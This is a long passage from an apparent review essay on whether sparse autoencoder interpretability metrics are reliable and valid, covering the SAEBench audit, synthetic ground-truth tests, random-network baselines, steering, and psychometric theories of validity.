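Only seven of the 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of these measure reconstruction or the share of latents that ever activate. The other three were RAVEL disentanglement and sae-probes with one latent and with five. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, each round of training produced a different winner. Chanin notes that this count proves little by itself, because picking winners at random would produce a different winner each round for about 13 of the 34 scores. But someone who had trained each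 variant only once would have had a clear winner to report.

This helps explain why the metrics' rankings agreed so much less on these close variants (an average correlation of 0.08) than on very different designs (0.44). Even within sparse probing, the variants' rankings from one latent and from ten correlated at −0.4. Rankings that are mostly noise will correlate at about zero whatever the metrics measure. Researchers therefore can't use the suite to choose between close variants, but the low correlation doesn't show that the metrics measure different things.

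One disagreement between the metrics persisted after retraining. Reconstruction error ranked the four variants in the same order every time, with the single nested dictionary first. On sae-probes with five latents, the variant with two nested dictionaries scored highest every time. The same variant would come first all three times by chance once in 16 tries, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the larger comparison in SAEBench, where nesting made reconstruction slightly worse and concept detection better.

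Research on what changes between training runs may explain why retraining affects some scores more than others. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear when the SAE was trained again. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually. The unstable latents still reflected structure that was present in every run, but each run divided that structure into latents differently.

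If so, a metric that depends on one latent could differ a lot between two SAEs that contain nearly the same information. In Chanin's data, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in sparse probing with one latent, but almost none of the variance in reconstruction error.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin also tracked four very different SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. A good metric should mostly rise as an SAE learns, and Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2024 that theirs did on average. Chanin found that SCR and TPP both fell when the evaluation removed 500 latents. When it removed ten, the usual number, TPP rose for all four SAEs, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

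Training could make an SAE worse in some respects, so the decline isn't quite the clear sign of faulty metrics that Chanin takes it to be. Karvonen and colleagues had observed that feature absorption increases with training, which might lower scores on a metric of how cleanly an SAE isolates concepts. Deciding whether a falling score is wrong requires SAEs whose quality is known.

### Testing the metrics on 16,384 known features

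Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial data for this purpose. They created 16,384 features, each a direction in a space with 768 dimensions, and made each activation by adding up the active ones:

x = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero when the feature is inactive) and b is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time, and some are active hundreds of times more often than others. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a general one is, just as something can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog.

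An SAE trains on the activations without seeing the true features, and researchers can then compare its latents with those features. One ground-truth score, a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), compares the directions of latents and true features instead of their values. The other, F1, measures how accurately each latent turns on and off with its best-matching feature.

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. A design called Matching Pursuit improved its reconstruction without learning the true features. Because the researchers knew the true features here, this is the best evidence that the split in SAEBench between reconstruction and the other metrics isn't just noise. But the data may favour Matryoshka SAEs, since most of its features are in hierarchies and nesting encourages an SAE to learn general concepts separately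 from specific ones.

In the audit, Chanin used the same data to test the metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, wrote artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and checked whether each ranked the SAEs in the same order as the ground truth. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose 4,096 latents exactly matched 4,096 of the true features.

Sparse probing did well, with a correlation with MCC of between 0.49 and 0.87 at 16 latents, depending on the type of concept. But it couldn't separate the better SAEs on the easiest task, because nearly all of them were over 99% accurate. TPP with ten latents removed had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC, so it didn't indicate which SAE had found the true features.

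The correlation between SCR scores and SAE quality was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500 removed, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten removed, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variations of the artificial data, the correlation with ten removed ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although Chanin used only five trained SAEs for each.

One possible reason is that SCR always removes a fixed number of latents. In a perfect SAE, one or two latents hold the irrelevant attribute, so removing ten also deletes several that the classifier may need, and removing 500 deletes hundreds. An SAE that spreads the attribute over many latents would lose fewer useful ones. This would also explain why the score can fall as training concentrates each concept in fewer latents. Chanin doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, SCR partly measures whether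 the number of latents removed suits the SAE.

Even when the true features are known, researchers still have to choose what to measure. For single concepts, sparse probing with 16 latents had a correlation of 0.49 with MCC but −0.22 with F1. F1 penalises latents that activate too often, while MCC depends only on their directions. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either one, which is a lenient standard. Someone who needs latents that activate only when they should has reason to prefer F1.

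### Which metrics hold up

| Metric | Steady when repeated on one SAE | Tracks known features | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing and sae-probes | Yes, especially sae-probes | Yes, by MCC | Rises |
| RAVEL disentanglement | Yes | Untested | Rises |
| Automated interpretability | Yes, as an average over 1,000 latents | Untested | Rises |
| SCR | Less so | Only when few latents are removed | Often falls |
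| TPP | No, at most settings | Not at the usual setting | Falls when 50 or more latents are removed |

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six. The evidence that sae-probes tracks true features is indirect, because the artificial test used a simplified version of sparse probing. Sae-probes also has trouble with close variants. In the retraining experiment, it gave a reliable signal with one or five latents, but not with two, ten or sixteen.

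Sparse probing also doesn't test an SAE's decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder so that each latent wrote the wrong direction back into the model. The SAE's reconstructions became useless, and its scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP collapsed. Its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed within noise of their original values because those metrics use only the encoder. They can show that a latent activates on the right text, but a researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour by adjusting latents also needs a metric that uses the decoder.

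These results weaken the claim that Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of eight metrics, since SCR and TPP are two of the five. The other three are RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. Chanin didn't audit absorption. These three metrics and the results on artificial data are still reasonable evidence that Matryoshka SAEs have better latents than their reconstruction suggests.

Chanin couldn't test RAVEL or automated interpretability on the artificial data. RAVEL requires a language model whose answers can change, and automated interpretability requires text to describe, but the artificial features are only directions with no meaning in words. This kind of ground truth therefore can't check automated interpretability, the score that developers use most directly to measure interpretability.

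## Scores that barely separate trained language models from random ones

Researchers can also test automated interpretability on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a high score shows that an SAE has found something a language model learned, SAEs trained on the random network should score much lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that their scores are often not much lower. Reconstruction metrics didn't distinguish the trained and random networks either, so in this case the metrics agreed but were uninformative.

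### Three random networks and a noise control

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs at several depths of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- The first had the weights the model started with, before any training.
- The second had new random weights, with the same mean and variance as each of the trained model's weight matrices.
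- The third also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network.

The experiment also included a control that should fail. It used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and was then scored on the fuzzing test. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, and random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random networks' reconstruction results were also generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

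Random networks with new weights resembled the trained model more than the untrained original did, possibly because their weights had the same overall scale as the trained ones. Loss recovered, the usual check on a reconstruction, isn't useful for any of the random networks, because they predict text very badly with or without the SAE. Heap and colleagues repeated the measurements with several seeds only on the smallest model, so the larger trained models could still have a small advantage over random ones.

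Automated scores were also about as good for the latents of a poor SAE as for those of the standard SAEs. The poor SAE, in the one-billion-parameter model, had a very small dictionary, only four active latents at a time, and clearly worse reconstruction.

### How widely a latent's activity spreads

In one of the random versions of the largest model, a latent activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Latents like this are easy to describe, since "the token Stark" predicts almost everything they do. (Llama missed the pattern here and wrote that the latent responds to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.)

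To measure how common such latents were, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a latent most and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that activates only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. If half of a latent's activation falls on "grams", a quarter on "cups" and a quarter on "spoons", its entropy is 1.5 bits.

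Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract things, and stayed lower in the random networks. The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The difference between trained and random networks was clearest for individual latents in the largest model. In the random networks, latents that responded to more varied tokens tended to have lower interpretability scores. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they responded to many different tokens and a description still fitted them.

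Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is a rough measure of abstraction. A latent that activates on "round" only when the word describes a shape would depend on context, which a network has to learn to use, but the latent's entropy would be 0 because it activates on only one token.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 also had high detection scores, but their latents, unlike those from the trained model, didn't reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE with a different seed. They suggest reporting stability across seeds alongside the interpretability score.

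### Why a random network has readable latents

One possible cause is that the structure comes from the text. Any given word is rare, so text is already sparse in the sense that SAEs look for. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz + noise, where z lists the features' strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W(noise)

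A random layer can change the directions of the features while keeping the same few active, so an SAE can still find that structure in the layer's output. This also fits the result for the noise control, which removed the link between a word and its vector.

Random networks may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed dense random noise through a small random network, and an SAE could encode the output almost as sparsely as the output from data with sparse features built in. Ordinary word vectors also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through such a network. The experiments used toy models, and Heap and colleagues did not establish which cause matters more in real transformers.

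Bricken and colleagues reported a different result in 2023, when automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues think model size explains the difference. In their results, random networks scored relatively low at the smallest model sizes, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed at larger ones. They suspect that latents become more specific, and so easier to describe, as SAEs grow. Their SAEs had 64 latents per activation dimension, so larger models got larger SAEs. The evidence for a trend with size is a little inconsistent, because an appendix to the paper describes the trained and random scores for the 70-million-parameter model as similar too.

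The type of data may also matter. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A rare word often has a distinct meaning, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare, so sparsity alone is less likely to reveal it.

### Random parts inside the SAE

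Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps the random directions it started with, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0.)
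- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
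| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and therefore that standard metrics can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

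It is too strong to say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. The paper's summary reports baseline scores of 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 on both for fully trained SAEs, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. Neither baseline does that well on both. Across the layers and models in the study, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

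The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a feature it is learning, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a learned feature, the decoder scored 0.637 on sparse probing and 0.681 on RAVEL.

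Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores depend only on the encoder, as Chanin showed by shuffling the decoder. Freezing the decoder still lets the encoder learn, so it isn't surprising that those two scores don't drop much. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of the latents then had automated interpretability scores above 0.7. Automated interpretability therefore did distinguish a random encoder from a trained one, although Heap and colleagues found that it often didn't distinguish a random language model from a trained one.

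The results still show that a good score doesn't prove learning. A random encoder reached 0.638 on sparse probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. On a later layer of Gemma, RAVEL hardly separated the SAEs. The fully trained one scored 0.51, and the three baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

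Another test of reconstruction used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. Matryoshka had done best on SynthSAEBench, where most features belong to hierarchies, but the features here were independent. So the ranking of designs also depends on the artificial data, and TopK's lead may not carry over to language models. On Gemma, SAEs with frozen parts competed about as well with fully trained ones under TopK as under the other designs.

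### Readable features that nobody trained

One could reply that the scores are correct. The "Stark" latent does respond to one token, and a person could learn in seconds to predict when it activates. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network performs basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation faithfully.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "feature". A representational feature is a direction that an SAE returns. A conceptual feature is a property of the data, such as being a noun. A computational feature is a component that the model's later calculations depend on. Automated interpretability tests whether a representational feature matches a conceptual one, and features from a random network can pass because the match is real. The test doesn't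 examine what later layers do with the feature.

The reply is convincing if the scores are meant to measure readability. But high scores still aren't evidence that an SAE has uncovered what training taught the model, because an untrained network can get similar scores. Heap and colleagues object to inferring learned computation from the average score alone. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs do find more there.

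### Whether interpretable SAEs are better for steering

Wang and colleagues tested 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, by steering with 100 randomly chosen latents from each. They found a weak correlation (τ ≈ 0.3) between an SAE's interpretability score and how well it worked for changing a model's behaviour. This suggests that how readable a latent is and whether the model uses it are only loosely related.

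To steer with a latent, they added its decoder direction v to the model's activation x while the model was writing:

x_steered = x + αmv

Here m is a typical scale for the latent, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength of the push. They chose α using five instructions and tested it on five others. A language-model judge gave each response three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero rating makes the score zero.

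The 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation is 0.16 to 0.42, so there is probably some relationship. But differences in sparsity may explain much of it. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The overall correlation also varied by language model, from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

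A weak relationship makes sense because the interpretability score ignores the decoder, while steering uses only the latent's decoder direction. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that decoder geometry, such as how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours, partly predicts how strongly one has to steer to get a fixed effect. The correlation was as strong as −0.55 in some conditions but weakened in deep layers.

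When Wang and colleagues selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, steering scores were 52.5% higher on average than with the best earlier selection method. The correlation between steering scores and interpretability disappears for those latents, so a developer who wants an SAE for steering would do better to test the effects of its latents than to choose it by its interpretability score.

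### SAEs against simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The test data included kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training data. They compared SAEs with a simple alternative, a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

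Even on the unfamiliar data, the linear probe had a 99.9% chance of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one. A classifier using a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. One using about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also lost accuracy on the unfamiliar data, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

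The same experiments produced a small rank reversal. Fine-tuning on chat data improved detection of harmful requests, but when the researchers also reset some latents, automated interpretability scores could fall below those of their earlier SAEs. They suggest the reset latents hadn't trained long enough.

Smith and colleagues also criticise the usual average, which counts every latent equally. An SAE could have thousands of clear latents that rarely activate and a few obscure ones that activate in nearly every sentence. Its average score would be high, even though a large share of the latents active in any given sentence would be hard to interpret. The researchers tried weighting each latent's score by how often it activates.

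The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, partly because of this test, but also because of problems such as feature absorption and other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) reported one of those results: SAE probes sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods didn't consistently improve the best result. SAEs did help Smith and colleagues discover that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect such flaws too.

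Marks, who had worked on the experiment with professors and nurses, argued that the SAEs' failure in the probing tests may be only weak evidence that their latents are wrong, because even an SAE that decomposed a model's activations perfectly might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe, but they still counted the result against SAEs as a practical tool. The size of the gap supports that narrower conclusion.

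Marks sees more promise in using human judgement to remove an unwanted concept when no labelled data isolates it, as in the professors and nurses experiment. Later work found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, and is less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved further from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues for judging methods by objective tasks tied to specific safety goals, and cites work at Anthropic where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Fundamental research on SAEs remained a low priority for the team, but its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced a new collection of them for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters.

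## What the disagreements show about interpretability as a measured property

Researchers have found conflicting scores for image models, saliency maps, circuits, topic models and the features of language models. Noise explains some of these conflicts, and a flaw in one of the metrics explains others. A conflict is evidence that interpretability is more than one property only if it would remain without the noise and the flaws.

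### How much disagreement noise can cause

Noise has to be ruled out first because it can make two good metrics look unrelated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* associates random errors with poor reliability, and systematic errors, or bias, with poor validity. Classical test theory, the statistical theory behind psychological tests, shows how much random error lowers a correlation:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

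Here r_true is the correlation metrics X and Y would have without random error, and reliability is a share of variance, as in the intraclass correlation.

When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the passages used to score latents from Pythia-160M, fuzzing had a reliability of about 0.35 and detection about 0.18. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same property, their scores would correlate at only about 0.25, the square root of 0.35 × 0.18. A researcher who observed that correlation therefore couldn't conclude that the tests measure different things.

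Researchers can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one, which psychologists call correcting for attenuation. With these reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of 0.6. But the correction is unstable when reliabilities are low. If the real reliabilities were 0.25 and 0.10, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of 0.95.

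Reducing the noise is safer. Averaging k independent repeats raises a reliability of ρ to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ten repeats, 0.35 becomes 0.84 and 0.18 becomes 0.69, which raises the ceiling on the correlation from 0.25 to 0.76.

The formula assumes that each metric's errors are unrelated to the true scores and to the other metric's errors. It also assumes that the reliabilities were estimated on the same kind of candidates as the correlation, and that the repeats varied every arbitrary choice that affects the scores. The formula applies to ordinary (Pearson) correlations, so it is only a rough guide to the rank correlations that are common in this field.

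Interpretability studies can easily break these assumptions. If fuzzing and detection use the same passages, one odd passage can shift both scores in the same direction and push their correlation above the ceiling. The choice of candidates also matters. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, warn that a sample with a narrow range lowers both reliabilities and correlations. This helps explain detection's low reliability and the weak agreement among SAEBench's metrics on Chanin's close variants of one SAE.

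Noise can't explain all of the disagreements, though. Independent random errors pull a correlation towards zero, but they make it negative only by chance, and they don't reverse the order of the same two models every time. In Locatello and colleagues' study, MIG and DCI Disentanglement conflicted even though each produced stable rankings. The small invented models that Shanklin and colleagues used to compare faithfulness metrics contain no noise. Chance is a better explanation for the near ties that Geng and colleagues counted as errors in ranking circuits.

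### Three levels at which metrics can differ

For conflicts that noise can't explain, Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three levels, adapting a scheme that political scientists developed for disputed concepts such as democracy:

- At the level of the concept, people disagree about which facts matter. One person may call an explanation faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it, and another may call it faithful if removing it lowers the model's score.
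- At the level of the specification, people share a concept but make it precise in different ways for different uses.
- At the level of the indicator, people want exactly the same quantity but estimate it with different procedures.

Suppose the makers of an index define democracy by universal suffrage but count only men's right to vote. Their index is a faulty indicator, and they can fix it by also counting women's right to vote. A critic who objects that no country is democratic without economic equality has a different concept of democracy, and measuring suffrage more accurately won't resolve the disagreement.

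Each level of disagreement calls for a different response. Researchers can settle a dispute over indicators by validating them, for example by checking whether they converge. They need to justify a choice of specification by referring to the intended use, and a dispute over concepts requires them to argue about what "interpretability" should mean.

| Area | Main conflict | Likely level | Reason to place it elsewhere |
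|---|---|---|---|
| Image autoencoders | Modular or compact representations | Specification | Some researchers may not count compactness as part of the concept |
| Input attributions | Sufficiency or comprehensiveness | Specification | The two may reflect rival concepts of faithfulness |
| Circuits | Same output or same mechanism | Concept | Each may suit a different use |
| Topic models | Word intrusion or word mixing | Specification | Unfamiliar words or harder questions can also change the order |
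| Image networks | People's confidence or their accuracy | Indicator | A feeling of understanding may matter in its own right |
| Language-model latents | Detection or fuzzing | Indicator | Detection tests whole passages, while fuzzing tests single tokens |
| SAE benchmarks | Reconstruction or concept detection | Concept | Developers may use reconstruction only as a stand-in for interpretability, which would make it a poor indicator |
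| Trained and random networks | Readable features or learned ones | Concept | The metrics agreed, so there is no reversal to explain |

Two metrics can differ at more than one level. Disentanglement scores, for example, can differ both in their formulas and in the tables those formulas are applied to. The formula determines whether a metric rewards modularity or compactness, so it is part of the specification. The choice between boosted trees and mutual information to fill in the table looks more like a choice of indicator, since nobody wants a representation that is modular according to boosted trees in particular.

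Shanklin and colleagues reconstructed eight metrics and argue, for two reasons, that nearly all the disagreement about attributions comes from how the metrics are specified. First, each metric checks an explanation against the model's scores on altered inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy and the disagreement isn't over the concept. Second, the reconstruction reproduces each metric's rankings exactly, so the metrics differ in the quantity they define, not in how well they estimate it.

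Neither argument is conclusive. The framework admits only metrics that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. This rules out any view on which faithfulness depends on the internal computation, so the shared standard is partly a result of which metrics qualified. The second argument would apply to any two formulas, because every formula computes its own quantity exactly. But different quantities can indicate the same property. Mercury and alcohol expand by different amounts when heated, yet thermometers use both to indicate temperature.

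A better test is whether anyone cares about the quantity for its own sake. People care about sufficiency and comprehensiveness in this way, but not about which replacement colour a saliency metric uses.

The rival concept that Shanklin and colleagues' framework leaves out is common in research on circuits. Under that concept, the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network can't all be equally faithful, even though they all reproduce the network's answers.

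What the results on random networks show also depends on which concept is being measured. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) recommends checking whether a score separates groups that should differ. For example, a scale of attitudes towards the church should separate churchgoers from other people. Heap and colleagues applied this kind of check to trained and random networks. The automated interpretability scores that did not separate the two may still measure readability, but not what a network has learned.

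### Agreement that comes from a shared method

Campbell and Fiske argue that researchers need discriminant validity as well as convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires that a score not correlate too highly with scores for properties it is supposed to differ from. A test of social intelligence failed this requirement in the 1930s because its parts correlated with a test of general mental alertness at least as strongly as they did with one another.

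Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can produce stable differences in scores. They describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. Agreement between two language models doing the same detection task is close to the reliability end of that continuum.

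One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Peers' ratings of the children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The reliabilities of the two courtesy measures were 0.82 and 0.28, which would allow a correlation of up to 0.48, so noise alone doesn't explain the low figure. The peers may have rated children they liked highly on everything.

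To separate traits from methods, researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and put all the correlations in a matrix. Suppose the traits are how predictable an SAE latent's activation is and how predictable its effect on the model's output is, and that the two are completely unrelated. A language-model judge rates each latent on both traits, and people separately try to predict the latent's activation and its effect in new cases.

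Suppose also that the judge gives higher ratings to latents about familiar topics, whichever property it is rating. With every score scaled to a variance of 1, let

judge's score = 0.4 × property + 0.8 × familiarity + noise

people's score = 0.9 × property + noise

If familiarity is unrelated to both properties, the correlations are as follows, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Activation, judge | Effect, judge | Activation, people | Effect, people |
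|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, judge | (0.80) | | | |
| Effect, judge | 0.64 | (0.80) | | |
| Activation, people | 0.36 | 0 | (0.81) | |
| Effect, people | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | (0.81) |

The highest correlation between different scores, 0.64, is between the judge's ratings of two unrelated properties. A researcher who had only those ratings might conclude that latents with predictable activations also have predictable effects. Repeating the ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the judge consistently favors familiar topics, which even raises the ratings' reliability.

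Campbell and Fiske check four things in such a matrix. Scores for the same property by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and they do, at 0.36. That correlation should also be higher than any between scores that share neither property nor method, which are 0 here. It should be higher than the correlation between different properties measured by the same method, but the judge's scores don't meet this criterion because they correlate at 0.64 across properties. Finally, the relationship between the properties should be the same for every method, but the correlation is 0.64 for the judge and 0 for people.

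Real interpretability metrics often share a method in this way. Geng and colleagues' three circuit scores came from the same runs, and the Machine Interpretability Score and the human test it predicts both reward the same shortcut, elimination. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) warn that agreement with poorly validated measures gives a false sense of security. Their example is software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Several such tools could agree because they all count arrests, which include false arrests and miss many crimes.

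A full matrix for interpretability would need to measure every property with every method. SAEBench partly does this, with several metrics each for concept detection and disentanglement, but it doesn't apply one method to both properties. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as method rather than property. Campbell and Fiske point out that this depends on the tester's intentions, since one tester can be trying to measure what another wants to exclude. In the invented example, familiarity contaminates the judge's ratings, but if the goal were to find latents that ordinary readers can grasp quickly, familiarity might be part of what the score should measure.

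### One property, measured badly

One response to the conflicts is that interpretability is a single property and the metrics measure it crudely. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, but that doesn't make temperature two properties. Cronbach and Meehl use temperature to show how a measurement can improve on the standard that first justified it. People originally judged heat by touch, and the mercury thermometer's readings matched those judgments fairly well. Different observers also got the same reading from the thermometer, and the melting points they measured with it were more regular. By the time kinetic theory explained why mercury expands, touch was no longer the standard.

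Interpretability metrics have faults that researchers could fix. Joshi and colleagues got high scores from pure noise, and Chanin's perfect SAE scored below some trained SAEs on SCR. If errors like these cause many of the disagreements between metrics, it is too early to give up on the idea that interpretability is a single property.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) provides the theory of validity that best suits this view. In that theory, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A correlation between tests can then be evidence of validity, but it isn't part of what validity means. Two valid metrics might correlate weakly because both are noisy, and two invalid ones might correlate strongly because they share a bias.

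The definition also requires defenders of the single-property view to explain what varies inside a network when interpretability varies, and how that variation produces the scores. Kinetic theory explained this for temperature, but interpretability has no comparable theory. Better instruments wouldn't remove every conflict, because two metrics can disagree even when both scores are exact. In the three-feature model, for example, {a} scores higher on sufficiency and {c} on comprehensiveness.

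These could reasonably be facets of one general property, much as vocabulary and arithmetic may both reflect general ability. If they are, reliable scores for the facets should correlate positively across many models. Prouteau and colleagues found a negative correlation between two human tests of topic models, which is weak evidence against this hypothesis.

### Several properties under one name

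Experiments now support Lipton's argument that interpretability is several things. Carbonneau and colleagues' sine-and-cosine representation was modular but not compact. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, the SAE's RAVEL score collapsed while its sparse probing score barely changed. An intervention that affects mainly one score is stronger evidence of two properties than a low correlation between the scores.

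Cronbach and Meehl observe that when two tests of a supposed construct correlate less than expected, nobody can tell from the correlation alone whether the fault lies in one test, the other test or the construct. Campbell and Fiske recommend considering whether neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait isn't a single thing. They add that a failure to converge may lead to a better concept, not just a discarded test.

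Splitting a concept is risky because there may be no natural place to stop. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that, strictly, every distinct set of measuring operations defines its own concept. By that rule, no metric could be wrong, because each would measure its own concept perfectly. Campbell and Fiske reject the rule for psychology and ask that each proposed trait be measured by at least two clearly different methods whose results show some convergence.

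Some of the proposed parts of interpretability don't yet meet that standard. The Modularity score and DCI Disentanglement, for example, both target modularity but can disagree widely about the same representation. Splitting "disentanglement" into "modularity" and "compactness" explains only part of the conflict between the metrics.

Splitting at least prevents people from assuming that two scores measure the same thing because they have the same name. Psychologists call this mistake the jingle fallacy, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends cautious names for constructs to avoid it. "Accuracy at predicting which passages activate a latent" is a clumsier label than "interpretability", but it has a narrower meaning.

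### A property that depends on the user and the task

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability in terms of what a person can understand, and people differ in what they can understand. Hoyle and colleagues' study includes a topic made up of financial abbreviations, and it seems odd to ask how interpretable that topic is without saying to whom.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem in psychology. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on other people, and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that users can validate a test together only if they accept largely the same theory of the construct.

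Jacobs and Wallach go further on fairness, which they call essentially contested, meaning it has several legitimate and sometimes conflicting interpretations. Their main example is a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker answered that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers proved that a tool like COMPAS can't satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides were really disagreeing about values, and that the mathematics hid this from the people most affected.

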